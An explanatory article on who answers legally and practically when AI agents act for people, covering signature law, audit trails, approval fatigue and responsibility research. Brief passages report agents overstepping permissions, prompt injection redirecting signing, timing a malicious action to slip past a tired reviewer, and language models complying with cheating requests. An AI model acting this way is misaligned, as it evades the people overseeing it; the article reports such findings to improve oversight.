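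Countries may take years to enact the model law, so businesses may want to write similar rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers such terms, though it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The draft gives three possible definitions of an unexpected outcome: an action outside the purposes set in the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the user's own settings. The parties can also list which systems each may use. Under one option, a party that uses an unlisted system bears the consequences of that system's actions and can't excuse them as unexpected.

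### Blaming the machine in California

If the neighbour sues for damage caused by the leaning wall, the rules on forming contracts won't help. In California, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the machine, an excuse that Medsker and Virmani considered empty, but they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Ana's firm could blame the company that developed the calculation agent, and the developer could blame Ana for not checking the soil report.

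### Signatures, seals and control of the key in the EU

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 distinguishes electronic signatures from electronic seals. Only a natural person can make an electronic signature. An organisation makes an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from it and has not changed. The terms can mislead American readers, because an engineer's seal in the US is personal. In EU terms, Ana's seal on a digital drawing would be a signature.

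The two also differ in legal effect at the highest, "qualified" level. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document is intact and came from the named organisation, but it doesn't show that any particular person agreed to the contents.

For an advanced signature, the level below a qualified one, the signatory must be able to use the key under their "sole control" with a high level of confidence. For an advanced seal, the regulation requires the organisation to have control but omits the word "sole", which suits an organisation where several employees and programs may issue documents.

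Whether an agent that triggers signing meets these rules depends on what it can do:

- **The agent can use Ana's key whenever it chooses.** This probably fails. Someone could argue that the agent is just a tool, since a computer always calculates the signature anyway. But ordinary signing software signs the file that Ana selects, whereas an agent may select the file itself, and a prompt injection could change its choice. She could not be highly confident that the key was under her sole control.
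- **The agent requests a signature and Ana releases the key.** This can comply. EU rules allow a provider to hold a signatory's key on a secure server. Under the stricter European standard for such services, the signatory's authorisation must be tied to the documents awaiting signature. The agent can prepare the request, but Ana must approve it on a device that the agent can't operate.
- **The agent triggers the firm's seal.** This can comply if the firm controls which documents the agent may seal. It is a good choice for routine records such as invoices, but it can't replace a signature from the engineer in responsible charge.

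Utah's notary law generally forbids anyone but the notary to use the notary's seal, but it lets the company that provides an electronic seal store it and apply it to complete that notary's own act. So a machine may apply the seal, as long as the notary has performed the act it certifies.

### Docusign's proposal for state filings

US secretaries of state keep the official records of companies. AI agents could soon change these records without a notary or any face-to-face check. *Agentic AI and Public Records*, a white paper on the website of the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), describes a business owner who discovers that an AI agent has replaced her company's officers without her approval. Its author, Jacob Dale, works for Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing agreements.

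Dale proposes that states move towards a machine-readable audit trail for filings that agents prepare. The trail would be a separate file kept alongside the filing, and a judge could also read it in plain language. It would record what information the agent received, what it produced and where humans made decisions, but would leave out the model's internal workings. For high-risk filings and those that carry a fee, states would require a log that reveals tampering. The human filer would remain fully liable for the filing's contents.

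The proposal's limits are sensible because clerks and courts mainly need to know what the agent filed and who approved it, and an AI model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. Dale also wants somebody outside the model to keep the trail, and wants it independently validated. That would protect the trail from later changes. But Docusign is well placed to sell such a service, so states should get advice from people with no product to sell before they write the requirement into contracts.

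A log is also weaker than a notarial act when the approval itself is disputed, because it may record only that somebody used the business owner's login. To detect someone using a stolen login, the state would need a separate identity check at the moment of approval.

### What agent records could borrow from notaries

Ana's signing screen and most of her project's logs belong to her firm, which may later want to blame her or protect itself. A notary with the same interest in a deed could not notarize it. For consequential actions such as filing the permit package, an outside witness could confirm Ana's identity and watch her approve the package. Washington's rule against direct benefit is a simple test for choosing that witness. It would exclude her firm and her client, and should also exclude a vendor whose agent prepared the package.

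The witness should also check what it can at the time of the approval. An investigator can learn from a log that Ana hurried her review, but only after the wall has leaned. A notary who doubts that a signer understands the document can refuse on the spot. A witness could similarly ask Ana to state the friction angle and show where it appears in the soil report. It could notice a mismatch between 38 and 28 without any engineering knowledge. This check goes beyond what an American notary does and is closer to the German practice of reading the document aloud.

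The witness should keep its own record and include refusals, because nobody can tell from a log of approvals alone whether the reviewer ever says no. Exceptions can easily weaken a separate record. In Utah, for example, notaries who work for law firms or title agencies don't have to keep a journal of that work. If they keep one anyway, it belongs to the employer, and the state official who oversees notaries can't inspect it.

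Criminals can impersonate witnesses too. Many states told the July 2026 meeting of notary administrators that deed fraud was their biggest challenge, and several reported a rise in fraudulent deeds, many involving forged notary credentials or people posing as notaries. The Uniform Law Commission's committee on deed fraud is considering stronger authentication for notarial acts and an electronic notification system for notaries. Such a system might alert notaries whenever someone records a document in their name, and engineers could send signatories similar alerts about approvals. Ana is unlikely to search a transparency log for approvals she never gave, but she would probably read a message saying that she had just approved a wall.

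A witnessed approval might take her ten minutes, which is reasonable for one permit package but not for every tool call her agents make.

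## What happens when people must approve many actions

Suppose Ana reviews her agents' actions without a witness, at three minutes each, and has six hours a day to do it. She can read

360 minutes ÷ 3 = 120 actions

If her agents propose 1,000 actions that day, she can read at most 12 percent of them. All 1,000 may still carry her name, because approving an action takes one click. To get through them all, she would have to spend less than 22 seconds on each.

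People who must approve many actions tend to stop examining them but keep approving them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Offices had a similar problem long before AI agents existed.

### Robo-signing and the Cigna denials

In 2010, lawyers defending American homeowners against foreclosure exposed what became known as robo-signing. To repossess a house, a lender often had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and similar documents a month. That is roughly one a minute over 21 eight-hour working days. He did not read everything he signed, and he did not sign in front of a notary.

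The records looked excellent because each affidavit had a name, a signature and a notary's certificate. Lawyers discovered the problem only by questioning Stephan under oath. At DocX, which prepared mortgage documents, even the names were unreliable because several employees signed as "Linda Green".

The five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion in 2012. DocX's former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. Few of the employees who signed the documents faced charges. Investigators had traced the signatures to people who had little say over how many documents they were given to sign.

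In the second case, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the health insurer Cigna used software to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments it covered for those diagnoses. When the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours if each claim had taken three minutes. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews took place after treatment.

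Cigna's internal records counted each doctor's denials, so the company could trace them to named people. Patients later brought a class action against the company rather than the doctors. No single denial could have proved that a doctor hadn't read the file, but an average of 1.2 seconds per case left little doubt.

### How often people approve agents' requests

Coding agents now put software developers in a similar position by asking permission to run commands. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93 percent of these requests, the company reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

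A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people were paying attention. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

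Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have helped very little.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something broke, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. But only a very large bias could explain a gap between 14 and 89 percent.

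This result complicates accountability because the more effective reviewer is an automated check, which no licensing board can question or suspend. The check also isn't good enough to work alone on important actions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some published approval rates measure decisions made by AI models, not people. OpenAI reports a 99.1 percent approval rate for actions that its coding agent, Codex, tried to take outside its restricted workspace. Another AI model reviewed those actions, so the rate doesn't measure how carefully people read approval requests.

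### Why people stop reading

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

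These answers probably make the respondents seem more careful than they are, since few people like to admit that they approve things unread. But about 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Ana might similarly pay attention to a filing even after she has stopped reading requests to open folders.

Some approval requests don't give even a careful reader enough information to decide. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or having flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request left out information users needed, and a few involved both problems.

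A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on what the file contains. Ana would have the same difficulty if she were asked to approve "calculate wall", because she couldn't see that the calculation would use 38 degrees.

The 290 reports can't show how often approvals fail, because people rarely write public reports about agents that behaved well. They do show that fatigue is only part of the problem, because even a rested reviewer can't find an error that the screen leaves out.

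### When more review is less safe

Sending more actions to a person seems safer, but it can have the opposite effect if each request makes the person less attentive to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity C, and then gets worse. On request number n, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

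r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

but never more than 1 or less than 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer still catches everything on the 25th request, but on the 45th the chance has fallen to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scored the risk of the less obvious ones, and actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, sending every action for review let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions let through 42 percent. Some dangerous actions then bypassed the reviewer, but the reviewer was less tired and caught more of the rest.

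An attacker can exploit the same weakness by placing one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the system sends 88 percent of harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious one arrives as request 45, and the reviewer approves it 40 percent of the time. If the system sends only 26 percent, the malicious action arrives as about request 14, and the reviewer catches it.

Turan chose the fatigue formula rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only what would happen if people tired in this way. The decline among Anthropic's testers is evidence that something similar does happen. But even early in a session, those testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh. Fewer requests would therefore help real people less than the simulation suggests, unless the requests also became easier to judge.

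### What the approver sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in November, tested this. In a typical case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, and the problem is visible only in the earlier step where the agent copied the rows.

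Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on legitimate ones. Each volunteer used one of four screens, so there were 120 decisions of each kind per screen.

| Condition | What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| C1 | The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
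| C2 | The exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| C3 | The same facts as C2, plus a sentence stating the combined effect, linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of the summary sentence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people using C3 approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people using C2, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have had no effect. It also didn't help when the harm depended on several steps, where people using each screen approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

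Better screens slow reviewers down. People took about twice as long with C3 as with C0, so at the median times a reviewer could handle about 650 requests in six hours instead of 1,300. People also refused 10 of the 120 legitimate requests with C0 and 17 with C3, although this difference could be chance.

These volunteers also had an advantage over Ana, because half of the requests they saw were harmful. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30 percent when only one screen in a hundred did.

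For Ana, the summary sentence might read "This sheet uses a friction angle of 38 degrees; the soil report gives 28", with a link to both documents. The links are essential because the software that writes these sentences can be wrong. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their software flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. They have not yet tested whether people notice a false summary.

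If software can detect that 38 and 28 don't match, it should stop the calculation rather than wait for Ana to notice the mismatch. When Hossain and colleagues let their software block actions, one agent carried out 6 harmful actions instead of 52 in 120 runs, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. Ana's attention is more valuable where the software can't decide, such as when two soil reports disagree.

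### Fewer and better-chosen requests

One way to reduce approval requests is to let low-risk actions proceed and stop only serious ones for review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this as the company's rule for its own use of Codex. But when OpenAI turns on its automated reviewer, a stopped action may never reach a person.

People do not necessarily review approval requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

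- **People who approved every action** blocked 60 percent of the excessive ones.
- **People who saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged**, including all seven excessive ones, blocked 54 percent.
- **People who set their own rules in advance** blocked 40 percent. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

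These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They later approved two thirds of the excessive requests. A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so they were probably too short for a lighter workload to help. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. The study still shows that a person can write a rule, receive the request it triggers and approve something outside the original task.

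People may pay more attention when asked to approve larger pieces of work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may need more correction, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone. But Ana can use her engineering knowledge to judge a plan like "Buy a soil report, use its figures, design the wall, then stop", which is hard to do with a single file operation.

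Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving each step. An earlier Anthropic study found that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. An interruption is good evidence that someone was in control. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the person was watching and satisfied or was away.

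Zhong and colleagues would let the agent work without interruption and have the user review the overall result at the end. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps every change separate from the user's real files until the user accepts or discards the result. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The tests don't show how many mistakes a person would catch in the final review, which could be long. But this approach would suit Ana's drawings, because she could compare the finished sheets with the soil report before anything reached the city.

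### Limits on approvals per person

Even well-chosen requests can be too numerous for one person to read, so a firm could cap how many each signatory may approve in a day. US laboratories that screen cervical smears already have such a cap. After reports in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing cancers, federal rules limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Supervisors must set a lower limit for any technician whose performance requires it, and someone must re-examine at least a tenth of the cases judged normal.

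With a cap of 120, Ana's agents would have to hold back 880 of their 1,000 actions or carry them out under a standing authorisation. The record should show that nobody individually reviewed the actions carried out under that authorisation, even though this is less reassuring than 1,000 approvals.

A cap on approvals is easy to evade if it counts clicks, because a firm could bundle 1,000 actions into one request. The cap should instead depend on the amount of material, such as the number of drawings or calculations. A firm could also hire more signatories, which is a good solution if they are qualified and have time to read what they sign. Otherwise, it only adds more people who sign without proper review.

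A cap doesn't ensure that people use the time well. Ana could still approve her 120 actions in two minutes. A cap also doesn't stop her skills from fading if she only checks agents' calculations and never does her own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These recommendations draw on research on automation more broadly, and there is much less evidence on how well they work for people who supervise agents.

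### Planted errors

A more direct way to test attention is to plant a harmless error and see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses the error could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

A few planted errors say little about a particular person. Suppose Ana sees three in a day and catches all of them. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would also catch all three with a probability of

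0.5³ = 0.125

or one day in eight. If she catches 20 out of 20, the evidence is much stronger. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 86 percent would manage that only about 5 percent of the time. At three a day, reaching 20 takes about seven working days.

Planted errors must resemble real ones. If the test always uses an absurd number, Ana will learn to spot absurd numbers but may miss a plausible one, such as the friction angle of 38 degrees. The system must also keep planted errors from taking effect. If Ana missed one and sealed the package, removing the error would invalidate her signature. The system should therefore run the test before the final approval, then reveal and remove the error before she signs.

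### Measuring the quality of review

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document in which a bank states what an agent may do, how independently it acts and what limits it. One level of independence requires a person to approve every material action. To claim this level, the bank needs logs showing that reviewers take time over the agent's proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more independent, regardless of its settings.

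This is a good rule because it ties a firm's claim that a person approves its agents' work to how its approvers behave. If Ana spent two minutes on forty sheets and changed nothing, and her other approvals looked the same, her firm could not make that claim.

Hsu and colleagues suggest planting errors and measuring approval times, edits and rejections. Mitchell and colleagues would also have someone re-examine a sample of past decisions to measure their quality.

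| Measure | Warning sign | How a careless reviewer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Long and short documents take the same few seconds | Leave the document open |
| Edits | The reviewer never changes anything | Change some wording |
| Rejections | The reviewer never refuses anything | Refuse a few harmless requests |
| Planted errors | The reviewer misses obvious mistakes | Learn what the planted errors look like |
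| Sampled quality | A second reviewer finds errors in approved work | Hope that the sample misses the bad work |

Sampled quality is the hardest to fake because a competent person repeats part of the work. Rechecking 5 percent of Ana's 120 daily approvals means repeating six, which takes only 18 minutes at her pace. The second reviewer should start from the soil report rather than Ana's conclusion, because someone who has already seen "approved" is more likely to agree.

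The other measures are more useful together. A low rejection rate might mean that the agent is excellent. But if Ana also takes four seconds per request and misses half of the planted errors, the agent's quality can't explain her record.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and employers could reuse the data to judge staff for other purposes. A firm could reduce this risk by using the measures to adjust workloads and opening individual records only if there is a dispute or a clear pattern of neglect.

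### Adding evidence of review to a signature

Ana's signing software could add evidence of how she reviewed the package to her signature. If she had caught the wrong angle, the record might look like this:

```
package:             5d2f...
review opened:       14:55
approved:            15:40
sheets opened:       40 of 40
sources opened:      soil report
confirmed by Ana:    friction angle 28 degrees
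corrected by Ana:    sheet 2, 38 changed to 28
approvals today:     9
workload set by:     ben.okafor
```

The software hashes this record, joins the result to the package hash, and asks Ana to sign the hash of both:

signed value = SHA256(package hash ‖ review hash)

Her firm then can't claim, after the wall leans, that her signature followed a more thorough review than it did. An outside service should make this record for important filings, as with the firm's other logs.

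The correction and the confirmed figure are the most valuable entries because Ana has to do something specific to produce them. If the friction angle field is blank, she has to look up the number in the soil report, whereas she could tick a box beside a prefilled 38 without checking it. She could still get the number from another agent, so the record is strong evidence of review but not proof.

Viewing time is much weaker evidence, especially if it becomes a target. If the city requires at least 30 minutes for a forty-sheet package, Ana can open it, answer her email for half an hour and then approve it. A script could turn the pages for her. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Cigna's 1.2-second figure was persuasive partly because the doctors had no reason to make their reviews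 look longer.

A minimum review time can still prevent accidental clicks, but the city should not treat it as a sign of care. If many approvals came one second after the 30-minute minimum, the city would have reason to check the work itself.

The last line of the record matters when the reviewer had more approvals than anyone could properly check. If Ben assigned Ana 1,000 approvals for one day, an investigator should question him as well as her. GMAC's affidavits named Stephan 10,000 times a month, but they did not name whoever decided that one person could sign that many.

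## Whether naming one person stops responsibility from spreading

If GMAC's affidavits had named both Stephan and the manager who set his workload, lawyers would have had two people to question, and each could have blamed the other. Requiring one person to answer for each action is supposed to prevent this shifting of blame.

### The case for a single signatory

People are less likely to act if they know somebody else could. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Among those who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 percent with one other listener and 31 percent with four. Ana may likewise skip the soil report if she expects her colleague Ben and the city to read it, but she has nobody to leave it to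 if hers is the only check.

Two papers from 2025 put the argument in mathematical form. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, and Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study procedures in which several people or machines contribute to one decision. In both papers, a participant is responsible for an outcome if they had a way to guarantee a different one, whatever the others did. This gives precise meanings to two kinds of failure:

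- **Diffusion of responsibility:** at least two participants are responsible for the same outcome.
- **Responsibility gap:** something undesirable happens and no participant is responsible for it.

Suppose Ana's firm files a package only if both she and Ben approve it. Ana decides first, and Ben sees the package only if she approves.

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed a different outcome | Result |
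|---|---|---|
| Both approve, and the firm files | Ana or Ben, by refusing | Diffusion |
| Ana approves and Ben refuses | Ben, by approving | One person is responsible |
| Ana refuses | Nobody, because Ben might have refused anyway and never got a turn | A gap, if the firm should have filed |

If the wall is unsafe and Ana and the other approver both approve it, each can say that the other should have stopped it. If the wall is sound and Ana refuses, she can say that her approval might have made no difference. If she decides alone, she is the only person responsible either way.

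For longer procedures, Naumov and Tao work backwards from the outcomes. Let W(a, S) be the set of points from which participant a can guarantee an outcome in the set S. If it is a's turn, a point belongs to W(a, S) when at least one option leads to another point in the set or to an outcome in S. If it is somebody else's turn, every option must do so. Participant a is then responsible for outcome o if the path to o passed through a point in

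W(a, all outcomes except o)

When both approve the package, the path starts at such a point for Ana and for Ben, so both are responsible.

Naumov and Tao prove two theorems about procedures in which participants take turns and know all the earlier moves:

- With two participants, a procedure can rule out diffusion only if one of them is a "dictator", who can secure any outcome from the start.
- With any number of participants, it can rule out diffusion only if it is an "elected dictatorship". However the decision unfolds, it reaches a point at which one participant can secure any outcome alone.

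In an ordinary example of an elected dictatorship, Ben assigns each package to Ana or to another engineer, Carla, and whoever gets it decides alone. Ben isn't responsible for a filing, because he couldn't guarantee what either engineer would do. But if he could also assign the package to himself, he would share responsibility for whatever Ana decided, since he could have made the decision instead.

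A single signatory is solely responsible for an outcome only if they have full power over it and nobody else has the power to prevent it. Under the US Constitution, Congress has full power over whether a bill becomes law, because it can kill the bill, or pass it and override the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for its failure, because either could have made it law.

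The order of decisions also affects who is responsible. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. If they choose their costumes separately and none match, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible. This is a good argument for having the signatory decide last, after seeing everything the agents have done.

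### What the theorems leave out

The theorems show who is responsible for a bad outcome, but not how often bad outcomes happen. A permit clerk who can reject Ana's package creates diffusion, because either of them could have stopped an unsafe wall. Suppose Ana misses one unsafe package in ten and the clerk misses half of those he sees. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

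0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

or one in twenty. Removing the clerk would make it perfectly clear whom to blame, and would double the number of unsafe walls. A city should obviously keep the clerk.

Committees have the opposite problem. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But if three engineers vote on a package this way, no single engineer can guarantee the result, so by the same definition nobody is responsible for it.

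A firm with a few approvers can find such faults by listing every case, as in the table above, but large procedures are much harder to check. Jiang and Naumov show that checking a procedure for diffusion is "Π₂-complete" and checking it for gaps is "Π₃-complete". No efficient general method can solve problems this hard unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A company with hundreds of agents and overlapping approval rules may therefore be unable to tell whether every outcome leads to exactly one person.

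The most serious limitation is the assumption that everyone knows all the earlier moves. Ana sees a finished sheet with 38 on it, but she may not know that the agent had read 28. She is still responsible by the papers' definition, because she could have refused to file. She could also have prevented every unsafe wall by refusing every package. The definition makes anyone who can refuse a package responsible, even if they see nothing on the screen that would give them a reason to refuse.

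Information about an agent's work is often hard to get. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks of an agent and what it does. People can inspect the work afterwards, watch it in progress or steer it. A signatory who decides last and sees only the result has done none of these before she is asked to sign.

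The theorems also assume that refusing has no downside. In practice, Ana may lose a client if she refuses a package, or her job if she refuses too many.

### Audit partners who had to sign

The formal argument identifies who is responsible, but not whether people behave better when they know they are responsible. Auditing provides some of the best evidence, because several countries began naming the partner who leads a company's audit, where readers had previously seen only the firm's name.

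In the UK, lead partners have had to sign in their own names since 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared audits before and after the change. They found several signs of improvement:

- Companies reported smaller "abnormal accruals", the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model can't explain. Large ones can be a sign of manipulation.
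- Fewer companies' profits landed just above a threshold that managers like to reach.
- Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts.
- Share prices responded more strongly to reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted them more.

Audit fees also rose, perhaps because auditors took more care. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, which could have made auditors more careful anyway, but the results held up in comparisons with companies in other countries.

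Researchers did not find the same improvement in other countries. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied a similar signature rule in the Netherlands and found no evidence that audits improved. The United States has required audit firms to name the lead partner on a public form since January 2017, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared affected companies with several control groups and found little evidence that the rule changed audit quality or fees in its first year.

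One explanation is that signing affects people more than being named on a form that somebody else files. This would fit Fuller's cautionary function, but Dutch partners did sign, so the Dutch result counts against it. Another is that naming partners adds little when they already face inspections, lawsuits and pressure from their own firms. The studies all rely on indirect measures of quality and can't distinguish between these explanations.

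These studies also test a smaller change than designers of agent systems have in mind. Each audit already had a partner in charge, known to the firm and its regulators, and the rules only made the partner's name public. Putting one named person in charge where nobody was before might have a much larger effect, but the studies can't show that. They do suggest that adding Ana's name to a register of agents, without changing what she must do or what happens if she doesn't do it, may achieve very little.

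### Cheating through a machine

Ana could also behave worse because an agent stands between her and the act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, tested this with a simple game. Participants saw the results of die rolls and reported them for money, with higher numbers earning more. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it. The machine's controls made a large difference:

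| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About half |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 12 to 16% |

In every case, one person gave the instructions and received the money, so no other human could share the blame. But people who would not type a false number were willing to turn a dial towards "profit" and let the machine report one for them. Naming one person therefore isn't enough to keep people honest if the controls let them avoid stating what they want done.

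Köbis and colleagues also tested who would carry out dishonest instructions. Most human helpers refused requests for full cheating, but the 2024 language models usually complied. Newer models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard they tried was adding an explicit ban on cheating in that task to the user's instructions.

The participants were anonymous, they faced no punishment and the sums were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show what a named, licensed engineer would do. But the differences between the controls are large enough that designers should take them seriously. Ana would probably never type 38 when the soil report gives 28, but she might well tell an agent to "keep the wall as cheap as possible", and a higher friction angle makes a wall cheaper. An approval that shows the angle makes her adopt that number, whereas a standing authorisation with a cost target lets her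 avoid looking at it.

### How responsible people feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions that it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Every action in the last emergency led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

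People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The groups with a choice did not differ significantly, so designers may be able to remove many bad options without making people feel less responsible.

The AI's help improved decisions only when it left participants one option, so the safest design was also the one in which they felt least responsible. Participants could still reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not save the drone.

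Overseers felt less responsible, but participants did not shift that responsibility to the AI's developer, whom they held about equally responsible in all four groups. The result for the AI is less clear, because the abstract reports no change while one statistical test found a difference between the groups with one and six options. If a firm relies on its overseers' sense of responsibility to keep them careful, an AI that makes the real decision can remove that motivation without giving it to anyone else.

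### How responsible they look to others

Other research from the same year seems to point the opposite way. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans. One member was a person, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. Nothing in the story showed which one had caused the mistake. Readers divided 100 points of responsibility between them.

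| Study | Whose share readers judged | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own | 48 | 41 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | Their own | 56 | 45 |

Readers assigned the human more of the responsibility when the human was paired with an AI, even when they imagined being that human. In the second study, readers also judged the human freer to act than the AI, which accounted for a little under half of the difference. They apparently saw the AI as software doing what it had been set up to do, and the employee as the one who could have questioned it.

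These were imagined events, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. The scale also offered only two options for assigning blame, so a reader who thought the bank or the software company was mainly at fault could not say so.

The two sets of results can both hold because people seem to assign responsibility to whoever was free to choose. In the drone experiment, the AI took away the human's choices, and the human felt less responsible. In the bank stories, nothing limited the human's choices, while the AI seemed constrained, so people assigned more responsibility to the human. The measures also differed. The drone experiment measured how responsible people felt after losing their options, while the bank experiment measured how people divided a fixed amount of blame.

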